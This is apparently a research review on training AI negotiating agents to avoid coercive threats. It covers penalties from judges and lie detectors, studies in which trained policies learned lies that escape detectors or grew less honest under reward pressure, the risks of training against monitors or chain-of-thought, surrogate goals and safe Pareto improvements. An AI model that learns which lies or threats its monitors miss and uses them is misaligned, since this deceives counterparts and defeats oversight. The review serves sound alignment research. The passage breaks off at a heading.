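PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6 per cent. The conference version, *Deception in Dialogue*, gives the same figure. By contrast, telling the instruction-tuned model to be honest raised its misalignment score from 0.49 to 0.65. This supports the idea that a penalty can change behaviour when an instruction doesn't.

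The improvement came with a drop of about a quarter in task reward, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider a significant sacrifice. Some loss is natural, since they designed the scenarios so that the house never had everything the buyer wanted, and an honest seller has to admit that. However, fine-tuning on filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so gentler training may provide much of the benefit.

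The main objection is that belief misalignment was both the training target and the reported result. Its correlation of 0.788 with human ratings came from dialogues by models not yet trained against the measure, and may not hold after that training. Gao and colleagues' proxies also agreed with the gold standard at first. A trained seller might have found phrases that make the estimating model record a corrected belief when a human buyer would still be misled. The results for the trained sellers include only task reward and belief misalignment, so they can't show whether this happened. Having people rate the trained sellers' dialogues would have tested this directly.

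It is also hard to say how much deception the training removed. Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who had no effect on the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67. A score of 0.49 would then mean that buyers were already ending up better informed on average, and that training made the seller more informative still. That would be welcome, but it would not mean that training had removed 77.6 per cent of the lies.

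The PPO run also may not have rewarded good deals. The general description of the method includes both task success and a penalty for deception, but the PPO run's label mentions only deception, while one KTO run's label mentions both goals. If the PPO run left out task success, it tested the judge's score J without the payoff U in the reward R = U − λJ. A seller that gets no reward for persuading the buyer has no reason to look for deception that escapes the penalty.

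The KTO run with both goals matches that reward better, and its misalignment of 0.29 was almost the same as the 0.28 that KTO reached without the task reward. But KTO trained for task reward alone earned less task reward than the original model. It evidently wasn't good at pursuing payoffs, so the penalty had little to counteract.

### When a penalty teaches silence

An older experiment combined a payoff with a penalty. In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained two language models to trade at a fruit stand. The seller was given the quality of the apples, bananas and oranges and the profit on each, and the buyer was given only its own preferences for them. The models first learned to imitate human dialogues, then trained in dialogues with each other. An agent earned 1 if the buyer chose the item best for that agent,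 0 if the buyer chose another item, and −1 if the dialogue ended without a choice.

The falsehood detector was a simple rule that searched the seller's messages for claims that a fruit was the best or the worst and compared them with the true qualities. A single false claim subtracted 2 from the seller's reward. Liao and colleagues tested the seller on 423 dialogues at each of ten points during training. The detector found between 6 and 41 falsehoods each time without the penalty, and never more than one with it. Human sellers had produced 18, and the model had produced 32 before any reinforcement learning.

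But the penalty also suppressed true claims. At eight of the ten points, the penalized seller never called any fruit the best or the worst. This is unsurprising given the rewards. Before reinforcement learning, 32 of the model's 82 such claims were false. At that rate, a claim would lower its reward by about 0.78 on average, and the best possible deal was worth only 1. The seller could see the fruits' qualities and might have learned to check them first, but it was easier to stop making such claims.

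Liao and colleagues tried two milder versions. One reduced the penalty from 2 to 1, and the other kept the penalty but added a bonus of 0.5 for making such claims. The results were unstable. With the bonus, the seller made 37 claims at the seventh test, 11 of them false, and six at the tenth, all true. A developer would want the last result, but Liao and colleagues could not explain why it appeared at some points in training and not at others.

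A penalty on threats is meant to make the agent hold back some of what it would otherwise say. But threats and ordinary offers often share a form, such as "Pay $9,200 or I...", and an agent that avoided every sentence of this kind would lose a legitimate source of bargaining power. A developer who counted only threats would conclude that the training had worked. The developer could find out whether the agent had learned to tell threats from ordinary offers by counting the offers too.

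The detector was also very narrow. In a sample dialogue, a seller trained without the penalty called its oranges "the freshest i have today". That was true, but the rule covered only "best" and "worst", so a false claim in the same words would not have been penalised. As with belief misalignment, the same detector was used to apply the penalty and to measure the results. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove the phrases it targets from a bargainer's speech, but not whether the seller became more honest.

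### Detector accuracy and drift from the original model

To distinguish honesty from evasion, an experiment needs a measure of deception separate from the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had one. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An AI assistant might know, for instance, that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The experiment then had four steps:

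1. Using 5 per cent of the examples, they trained a lie detector. It was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of the original model, meaning the numbers the model computes while processing an answer.

2. They used the detector to label the other examples. A lie that escaped was worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. These values stand for cheap reviewers who like a convincing lie and expensive reviewers who see only the answers that the detector flags. A simulated reviewer preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie about 12 per cent of the time.

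3. They trained a policy on these preferences. Some runs used GRPO, in which the policy tries out its own answers and a reward model scores them. Others used DPO, which learns directly from the existing pairs, so the policy never experiments.

4. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's answers with the background facts to decide which were deceptive. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time.

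Although the detector used activations, it resembles a judge of threats because it in effect classified text. The activations came from the original model reading a finished answer, not from the policy as it wrote one.

With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When it caught 95 per cent, only 8 per cent of the trained policy's answers were lies, compared with 22 per cent for the original model. When it caught 57 per cent, 93 per cent of the answers were lies, and nearly all of them escaped the detector used in training. The change came abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70 per cent. DPO was much safer. With a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, 15 per cent of the policy's answers were lies, and the share stayed below 25 per cent at all realistic detection rates.

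The GRPO policy went on lying until the detector caught about two thirds of lies, twice the threshold given by the simple arithmetic at the start of this section. That arithmetic holds only if the policy can't tell which lies will escape. A lie is then worth 2 − 3t on average, where t is the share that the detector catches, and the truth is worth 1, so lying is worth less than the truth once t exceeds a third. But the policy had learned which kinds of lie escaped. By the same reasoning, a judge that caught 69 per cent of threats would probably not be enough to make the van's seller haggle honestly.

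The strength of the KL penalty also made a large difference. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, a policy trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies around 90 per cent of the time, while a strong penalty brought deception down towards zero. When the detector caught about 91 per cent, the penalty's strength mattered much less. At the weakest settings, the policy's answers became repetitive and followed a fixed template.

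Cundy and Gleave think accurate detectors work partly because they leave the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. Among 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector that catches 95 per cent misses 3,000, and one that catches 57 per cent misses nearly 26,000. With fewer examples, the reward model can't learn what the missed lies have in common, so it can't reward the policy for telling similar ones. When they substituted a reward model that had learned directly which lies the detector caught, the policy became honest only with a more accurate detector.

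This explanation is less reassuring about negotiators trained on R = U − λJ. The judge scores their messages directly, so no reward model obscures its blind spots, and more capable models may need fewer examples to find them. But a judge in the training loop can react to new kinds of message, which a reward model trained on a fixed set of lies can't do. Direct penalties can also work. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models trained to write code stayed honest when the developers limited drift and set high penalties for detected lies.

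The evasive policies also suggest a way to improve the penalty. Most of their lies scored below the detector's cut-off, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught more lies but also produced more false positives. Because the training reduced the detector's score to pass or fail, a lie just under the cut-off got the same reward as one that looked completely innocent. A graded penalty would at least have lowered the reward for borderline cases.

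### Larger models and unfamiliar conversations

Cundy and Gleave did not know whether their results would hold for larger models. Detectors improve with model size, but models also get better at learning what the detectors miss. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment at FAR.AI with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and smaller Qwen models. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies fell from 34 per cent of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14 per cent for the largest. There was no clear trend with less accurate detectors.

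Part of the explanation is that larger models were more honest to begin with. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two factors that affect the final rate of undetected lies: how deceptive the model was before reinforcement learning, and how strongly the reward model favoured such lies. The two mattered about equally in most of their comparisons. But at lower detection rates, the larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. A developer training a negotiator would therefore want both a good judge and a starting model that rarely makes threats.

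They also tested a cheaper procedure that is closer to a judge's penalty. Nobody reviews the flagged answers, and each one loses points whether or not it is true. When the detector caught at least 90 per cent of lies, this procedure left roughly 10 to 20 per cent of answers as undetected lies, about the same as the version with reviewers. It worked even with a detector that wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful answers.

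That tolerance for false positives may not extend to bargaining. The dataset doesn't measure how useful answers are, so the experiment wouldn't record any harm from wrongly penalizing truthful ones. A negotiator that kept losing points for ordinary offers might stop making them, just as the fruit seller stopped praising its fruit.

Lie detectors often produced false positives on unfamiliar text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on answers written by other models, then applied them to answers from the model they were training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, detectors set to catch nearly all lies flagged more than half of the truthful answers. With Qwen models, detectors trained on a different dataset flagged over 30 per cent of truthful answers when set to catch 90 per cent of lies. A judge trained on threats written by people could similarly flag an agent's harmless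 messages, so its developers would need labelled examples from the agent itself.

The training was also fairly mild. Hollinsworth and colleagues held the KL divergence at about 0.15 and acknowledge that aggressive training may go further. If they measured it over whole answers, as Gao and colleagues did, the policy moved less than it would by choosing the better of two answers, which gives a divergence of 0.19. They also kept the detector out of the reinforcement-learning loop and did not test language-model judges. Their results are good evidence that an accurate detector can promote honesty under gentle training, but weak evidence about how a negotiator would behave under strong pressure to find better deals.

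### From lies to threats

An answer in these experiments is deceptive if it contradicts or hides the background facts. The facts may not be enough to determine whether a statement is a threat, because people can disagree about the baseline, as with the supplier who wanted a two-year contract. Until someone settles which baseline applies, the claim that a judge catches 90 per cent of threats has no definite meaning.

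Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by writing the baseline into the practice scenarios. The seller's private instructions might specify that another bidder is waiting, or that the seller has no reason to advertise against the buyer except to apply pressure. The judge could be given those instructions, just as the model that scored deception for Abdulhai and colleagues was given the true features of the house. With this information, which the buyer lacks, the judge could detect a false warning or an invented rival. It would need the information only during training. However, real negotiations rarely have an agreed baseline, and an agent trained only on clear cases might behave differently in disputed ones.

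Honesty training would not remove threats by itself, because a threat can be sincere. If the van's seller really will pay for hostile advertisements, saying so is truthful. The threat even lowers belief misalignment, since the buyer now knows what would happen after a refusal. A comparable measure for threats would have to estimate how badly the buyer expects to fare after refusing and compare that with the baseline. Even a politely worded hint about the buyer's reputation would then count against the seller if the buyer understood it.

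Keeping the policy close to the original model may also do more harm in bargaining than it did for lies. The original model could already tell the truth, so staying close to it did little harm. A negotiator has to change to get better deals, and a KL penalty discourages learning to haggle as well as learning to threaten. If a developer weakens the penalty so that the agent can learn to bargain well, the agent can also more easily learn which threats the judge misses.

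## The case for keeping the judge out of the reward

An agent can learn which threats a judge misses only if the judge's score affects its training. A developer could therefore leave the score out of the reward, discourage threats in some other way, and use the judge only to test the trained agent. A good result would then be stronger evidence that the agent doesn't make threats, because training would not have rewarded it for scoring well with that judge.

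### The judge as a final test

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* supports this with a calculation about AI systems in general, which works the same way for negotiators. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an agent, and 10 per cent of them produce agents that don't coerce. The judge passes 90 per cent of those agents and fails 90 per cent of the coercive ones. Out of 100 agents, it passes 9 of the 10 that don't coerce and 9 of the 90 that do. If the developer discards every agent that fails and tries another idea, the first agent to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being one that doesn't coerce.

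If the developer puts the judge's score in the reward and a coercive agent needs only a small change to pass, MacDermott expects training to make that change, so that coercive agents pass too and the chance stays at about 10 per cent. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker to give £1 million to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will find a French speaker, but putting up a poster with the sentence and the prize will probably find someone who looked up the translation.

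The 50 per cent follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10 per cent is a guess about what training would do, as MacDermott acknowledges. The method also takes between five and six training runs on average, because only 18 agents in 100 pass. A second judge of the same quality, with unrelated errors, would raise the chance that a passing agent is good from 50 to 90 per cent but would require about eleven runs. If only 1 per cent of ideas worked and good agents were only twice as likely to pass as coercive ones, that chance would be about 2 per cent. Trying again also helps less if the ideas tend to succeed or fail together.

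A developer who uses the judge only to choose among finished agents may still, after enough tries, get an agent whose coercion the judge misses. But this selects for the judge's errors much more weakly than training does, because those errors have only six chances to affect the result when there are six finished agents, compared with 8,000 in a training run of 8,000 negotiations.

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out what the developer gives up. Applied to negotiators, its formula is:

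odds that a passing agent is good = (share of good agents that pass ÷ share of coercive agents that pass) × odds before the test

Training against the judge usually makes the fraction smaller, but it may also improve the odds before the test. Suppose it raised the share of good agents from 10 to 60 per cent, and every agent then passed. The judge would be useless as a test, but the developer would have a 60 per cent chance of a good agent after a single run, which is better than a 50 per cent chance after five or six runs. Cundy and Gleave's experiment with lie detectors suggests that the share can rise or fall a lot, depending on how accurate the detector is.

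The reply also suggests a better use for the runs that fail. Without putting the judge's signal in the reward, a developer can compare its results across training methods, learn which methods tend to produce coercive agents, and stop using those methods.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on the technique they use to analyse how the model produced it. This rule allows penalising threats, because a negotiator's messages are final output. The developer could use one judge in training and keep another for the final test, but this works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Two language models with similar instructions would probably miss many of the same veiled threats.

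Keeping a judge separate also takes some care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one technical error that exposed the CoT, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to a training signal. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected both Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge of threats could leak into training in less obvious ways, for example if engineers used it to filter training data or decide when to stop a run.

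A judge kept entirely out of the reward does nothing to discourage threats while the agent is learning, so the developer may discard one agent after another. The developer therefore needs another way to influence what the agent learns.

### Penalising harm instead of wording

One option is to base the penalty on what would happen to the other side if it refused. Let v₀ be the other side's payoff if the agent had never approached it, and v₁ its payoff if it refuses and the agent then does what it proposed. The proposal counts as coercive if both of these conditions hold:

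1. v₁ is lower than v₀, so the other side would be worse off than if the agent had stayed away.
2. Carrying out the harm would leave the agent worse off than doing nothing.

*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a forum post, uses similar conditions. It points out that trade negotiators constantly threaten to walk away, but that walking away only leaves the other side where it started. The second condition protects ordinary competition. A shop chain might say, "Sell us your shop or we'll open one next door." The owner would lose customers, but if the new shop would be profitable anyway, the chain has a good reason to open it other than to pressure the owner.

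The test depends only on what follows a refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same step for telling threats from offers, comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. A seller therefore can't escape the penalty by combining a threat with a discount.

In this example with invented figures, the buyer values the van at $10,000 and could buy a similar one elsewhere for $8,500, so v₀ is $1,500. Hostile advertisements would cost the seller $100 and lose the buyer $2,000 in business. The reward is the seller's payoff U, minus a penalty of (v₀ − v₁) / $4,000 only if both conditions hold, where $4,000 is the bargaining range.

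| What the seller does | v₁ | U | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggles and sells at $8,000 | $1,500 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks for $9,200 or will sell to the next bidder | $1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for $9,200 and openly threatens the advertisements | −$500 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Asks for $9,200 and hints at the advertisements | −$500 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The buyer turns down the ordinary offer of $9,200 because the other van is cheaper. The buyer pays under a threat, since $800 is better than losing $500. The hint now earns no more than the open threat, but it earned 0.75 when the penalty came from a judge that barely detected it.

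The developer can find v₁ by copying the simulated negotiation at the moment of the proposal, making the buyer refuse, and letting the seller act. Real outcomes alone wouldn't be enough, because a seller whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out.

This method doesn't penalize bluffs, because if the seller would drop the threat after a refusal, no harm occurs in the copied negotiation. Training could then produce agents that threaten often and never follow through. Their bluffs would be less destructive than real threats, and a buyer that was also learning might start to ignore them. A developer could also penalize belief misalignment, since the bluff would have given the buyer a false belief about the advertisements.

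The test can also give the wrong answer if v₀ is poorly chosen. In Nozick's best-known example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. If v₀ describes an ordinary day, refusing leaves the slave no worse off and the proposal passes the test. The test gives the right answer only if v₀ describes a world in which the owner never had any power over the slave. A negotiating agent could exploit the same mistake by damaging the other side's position and then offering relief in exchange for concessions, so the simulation for v₀ should leave out all of the agent's earlier dealings with the other side.

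But even that baseline sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people who will both die unless they exchange food and water. Refusing can't leave either of them worse off than if they had never met, so the test would accept any price. Kiener reports that the philosopher Joel Feinberg regarded some offers as coercive when the recipient's only alternative was unacceptable. The test can also be too strict. A supplier who threatens to sue over a small unpaid bill might spend more on the case than it could recover, while the customer would lose the legal costs. Both conditions hold, so the test would penalise the supplier for demanding money it is owed.

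The second condition also has exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion*, carrying out a threat after a refusal is usually pointless, but it can build a useful reputation, and a powerful party may lose almost nothing by doing it. An AI agent might bargain thousands of times and be able to post a damaging review at little loss to itself. The developer should therefore ignore any benefit from making later threats more believable, and count even a very small loss from carrying out the threat.

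Finally, the program has to count the harm in the payoffs, not just the price, as in the simple training episode. An agent trained with this penalty could learn to threaten whatever the program leaves out, such as someone's reputation or a person who takes no part in the negotiation. The payoff-based test is also a proxy, and although it is harder to fool with careful wording than a judge is, a developer can make it accurate only by working out in advance which harms matter.

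### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to change what agents care about, so that threats against them do less damage. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent to draw threats towards something harmless. For example, the van's buyer could make its agent care as much about the seller burning $100 as about the seller spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The seller could then get the same concession by threatening to burn the money. If the agent refused and the seller carried out the threat, the buyer would lose nothing instead of $2,000.

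The two threats cost the seller the same and work equally well, so the seller may need a reason to switch. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper for the same effect. For instance, a threat to burn $95 might work as well as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. The seller also has to believe that the agent has this goal.

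Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats in this way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. Each scenario had three versions: a normal threat, such as spreading damaging rumours; a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money; and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model chose whether to give in, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to each version. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the normal one, and to treat other situations as before.

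They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered normal ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing, and also trained the model to keep its usual responses to normal threats and to refuse pointless ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** One call to the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a second call rewrote it as a normal threat, and a third call responded to the rewritten version. The third call never saw the original, so the model couldn't refuse simply because it knew that burning money would harm nobody.

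Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, scaffolding was close behind, and prompting was much worse. The order was the same for all the models tested, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its scaffolding results covered only 55 of 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 also learned better from its own answers than from those of the stronger GPT-4.

Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. It changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent in 1,216 scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 per cent if the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent if it didn't. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on tests of general ability, while prompting made some models noticeably worse. Oesterheld and colleagues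 therefore favour scaffolding overall.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers adjusted the prompts to correct both problems, so the results don't show how models respond to threats by default. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also old. More importantly, no model played the threatener, so the experiment can't show whether a threatening agent would switch to the harmless version.

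A surrogate goal also doesn't stop anyone from making threats. It removes only the damage from a refusal, and the seller has the same chance of getting $9,200 as before. Adding the payoff-based penalty could make threats more attractive. Burning the seller's own money doesn't lower the buyer's payoff, so a surrogate threat would incur no penalty and earn 0.8, compared with 0.5 for haggling and 0.3 for a harmful threat. Training would discourage harmful threats but encourage harmless ones. A developer who mainly fears destructive conflict might accept this, but one who wants agents to bargain honestly would not.

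### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

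Before playing, they agree to write their choices on slips of paper and let the slips determine the result. The agreement turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

No result is worse for either player. The formula also keeps the payoffs in the same order and proportion, so each player should choose as before. The players can achieve these payoffs because the second player has another move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. If the first player's slip reads "dare" and the second's reads "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives back 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both slips read "dare", the players draw lots so that both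 actually dare five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve.

The players don't have to agree on what would have happened without the slips or which result would have been fair. That is an advantage over a judge, which can't label a threat without some fair baseline. However, the players have to be able to make binding commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such improvements were much more common in randomly generated games when players could also commit to pay each other, but did not test trained agents.

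The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test language models in bargaining situations as part of its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The tests would check whether models make commitments incompatible with such improvements, fail to suggest one when it is clearly advisable, or misunderstand how they work. The testing would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The group focuses on these clear errors because broader attempts to change how models bargain might backfire, for example by delaying useful commitments.

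The agenda's proposals for training are modest and don't include a penalty for making threats. AI companies could include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in the training data and avoid rules that would make these improvements impossible later. A strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval might prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when it could no longer reach any human, so the agenda suggests a narrow exception.

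The agenda also notes that such agreements could fail if an agent demands more because it knows a breakdown will do less damage. The other side may then refuse to take part unless it can check that the agent's demands are the same as they would have been without the agreement. A developer who gave a negotiator a surrogate goal and then trained it for payoff would have to watch for this, because training might teach the negotiator to take advantage of the lower risk.

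### Why someone still has to read the messages

Supporters of a judge can reply that payoffs are rarely visible outside a simulation. In a real sale, the seller's developer doesn't know what the buyer could pay elsewhere or how much hostile advertisements would hurt. Some harms are hard to quantify even in an invented scenario. In one of Smith and colleagues' tests, an agent threatened to file another report about its counterpart's delays, which would lead to a formal review of the counterpart's position. A program can't subtract that harm from a payoff until a person or a model has read the message and estimated how much harm the review would do.

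Surrogate goals also depend on interpreting messages. In the first step of the scaffolding method, a language model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. The model's mistakes don't directly reward the threatener, but a threatener trained against an agent that uses this method could learn which messages the model misreads.

Language models can recognise at least some threats. In Smith and colleagues' tests, the overseer named the coercion in 80 per cent of the cases where agents voiced threats and it still rejected their requests. But most of those threats were explicit, so this is weak evidence of how well a model would recognise a hint.

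A developer could combine the approaches by having a judge estimate the other side's loss after a refusal, instead of scoring how threatening the messages sound. That would extend the payoff-based test to harms that the program can't calculate. But it would also put a learned score back into the reward, so the agent might learn to threaten harms that the judge underestimates. The developer could reduce this risk by using exact payoffs wherever the simulation provides them and keeping a separately built judge for the final test.

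## Does training for better deals push agents toward coercion?

The more coercion improves an agent's deals, the more strongly training pushes the agent toward threats the judge misses. If threats don't improve its deals, training gives the agent no incentive to learn them in any form, and even a mediocre judge may be good enough.

Experiments on agents trained only for payoff should help answer this question, but no published one appears to have counted threats. Researchers measured prices, honesty and firm language instead, but deception and hard bargaining are different from coercion. A van seller who invents a rival bidder deceives the buyer, and one who truthfully calls $9,200 a final price bargains hard, but neither makes a coercive threat, because a buyer who refuses loses only the deal. The categories can overlap, since a false "final price" is both hard bargaining and deception.

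In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used human dialogues and reinforcement learning to train agents to play Deal or No Deal, a game of dividing books, hats and balls. According to *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), the agents misrepresented their intentions. Chang's own agents exchanged only numerical offers and trained against opponents that conceded on a schedule, opponents that matched concessions, and copies of themselves. In some cases they learned to use non-credible threats, which are threats that would leave a player worse off if carried out. For example, if one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse, a threat to refuse any small share isn't credible, because a small share is better than nothing.

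By the definition used here, these agents learned to bargain hard, not to coerce. They could only make, accept and reject offers, so the worst they could threaten was no deal. Chang also found that their threats made the results fairer.

### Training a language model on price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with language models. A buyer and a seller haggle over a household item such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and the maximum is always higher, so a deal is always possible. In each round, both send a numerical offer and a written message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. For example, a bid of $2.10 and an asking price of $1.90 would give a price of $2.00. If they run out of rounds, neither side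 gets anything.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to capture as much as possible of the surplus, the difference between the buyer's and seller's price limits. They used two learning algorithms, GRPO and a variant, CISPO, that restricts each update less tightly. In some runs, only the buyer or only the seller learned, against an unchanged copy of the original model. The learning agent knew both limits, while its opponent knew its own limit and the range containing the other. The training included a weak KL penalty.

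Another model, GPT-5.2, then read each transcript along with both true limits. It scored what the agent had said about its own limit on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Compared with the original model, the trained agents changed as follows:

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour (share of surplus) | Change in honesty score |
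|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

In the van example, a shift of 0.45 would move the price by $1,800. The CISPO seller pushed so hard that its average price ended up slightly above the buyer's limit, like selling the van for $10,100 to someone who can pay at most $10,000. The buyer could have refused and lost nothing, so this was hard bargaining and misleading talk against a weak opponent, not coercion. It still harmed the buyer, and it also hurt the seller, whose rate of completed deals fell by 28 percentage points.

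The original model scored about 2 for honesty, so the CISPO seller went from mostly withholding information to mostly misleading the buyer. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers' scores fell further, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. The price shifts and the loss of honesty also appeared in tests with goods costing up to $10,000. The reward didn't depend on honesty, so the loss was a by-product of pursuing better deals. The KL penalty didn't prevent it, but Cundy and Gleave's experiment with lie detectors suggests that a stronger penalty might have.

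Ranking the rewards during training made the loss of honesty worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared 16 negotiations of each scenario and replaced their rewards with ranks from worst to best, which discards how much better one negotiation was than another. Without the ranking, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18, half as much as with it, and the GRPO buyer's fell by 0.30. A developer could therefore reduce the incentive for a slightly profitable lie, and perhaps for a slightly profitable threat, by training on the rewards themselves instead of their ranks.

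Other runs trained a single model to play both roles. In theory, a buyer that learns alongside the seller should stop responding to empty talk, but the experiment gives this idea little support. The trained model was more effective as a seller than as a buyer, and it closed fewer deals with itself than the original model had. In one setting, the two sides obtained 83 per cent of the possible surplus, down from 90 per cent. When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers also became about 0.15 points more trusting on a similar 0-to-4 scale. However, different judges agreed poorly about trust, and a buyer might learn to ignore empty threats more easily than false claims about costs.

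The honesty scores are more reliable as averages than for individual negotiations. GLM 5.2, a model from another company, rescored 11,760 negotiations and ranked 16 sets of results in almost the same order as GPT-5.2, with a rank correlation of 0.979. On individual negotiations, the two judges gave the seller the same score 76 per cent of the time and the buyer the same score 70 per cent of the time. One of the researchers also rated 20 negotiations without seeing the models' scores, and matched GPT-5.2 exactly in only 27 per cent of ratings, compared with 56 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models had disagreed on 15 of the 20, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary cases.

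GPT-5.2's errors were also mostly too lenient. In one sample it gave 3 per cent of sellers the score for outright lies, while Fable 5 gave it to 25 per cent. This bias matters little when a researcher compares averages from the same judge, but it would matter much more in a reward, because training scores each transcript separately and could exploit a judge that consistently gives the worst score too rarely.

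### Pressure carried by numbers

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested the trained agents without written messages, so each side saw only the other's offers. This separates what the agents gained by talking from what they gained by demanding more.

For buyers, the effect of removing messages depended on the training algorithm. In the setting it had trained for, the CISPO buyer paid less than the midpoint between the two limits by 0.22 of the surplus when it could send messages, and almost exactly the midpoint when it couldn't. The GRPO buyer paid about 0.15 less than the midpoint with or without messages. When both sides knew both limits, both buyers lost most of their advantage without messages. The original model paid about 0.2 more than the midpoint with or without messages, so the trained buyers relied on text in some settings, but not for everything they had gained.

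Trained sellers relied mainly on aggressive offers. The GRPO seller got equally high prices without messages. The CISPO seller did too when it made a sale, but without messages its rate of completed deals fell from 76 to 30 per cent in the setting it had trained for, and from 63 to 2.5 per cent when the seller was the side with less information. Its messages seem to have made extreme demands easier to accept, but not to have caused the high prices.

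In one sample negotiation, the trained model wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as the original model, while its offers went past the other side's limit. A judge that read only the words would have given both the same score. That would be correct for a judge of threats, because an extreme asking price is still an ordinary offer if the buyer can refuse it without loss. But prices can also be used to threaten. A supplier could raise the next price after every refusal, and a regular customer would soon learn that refusing means paying more later. Whether this is coercive depends on the baseline, as it did with the two-year contract, but a judge that never sees the prices can't detect it. The judge should therefore read both the offers and the messages, in the order the agents sent them.

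The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that misleading statements alone do much to get an agent a better deal. Five models without this training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, negotiated against copies of themselves. When only one side knew both sides' limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, yet it got the worse deal on average with every model, the opposite of what game theory usually predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, informed sellers captured 29 per cent of the surplus and uninformed buyers 70 per cent.

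The offers explain most of this. About two thirds of uninformed agents opened with a demand beyond the other side's limit because they didn't know the limit. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's observation that weakness is often strength in bargaining, since ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position. When they removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, uninformed buyers kept about half of their advantage and uninformed sellers kept most of theirs.

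### Bluffs and final offers

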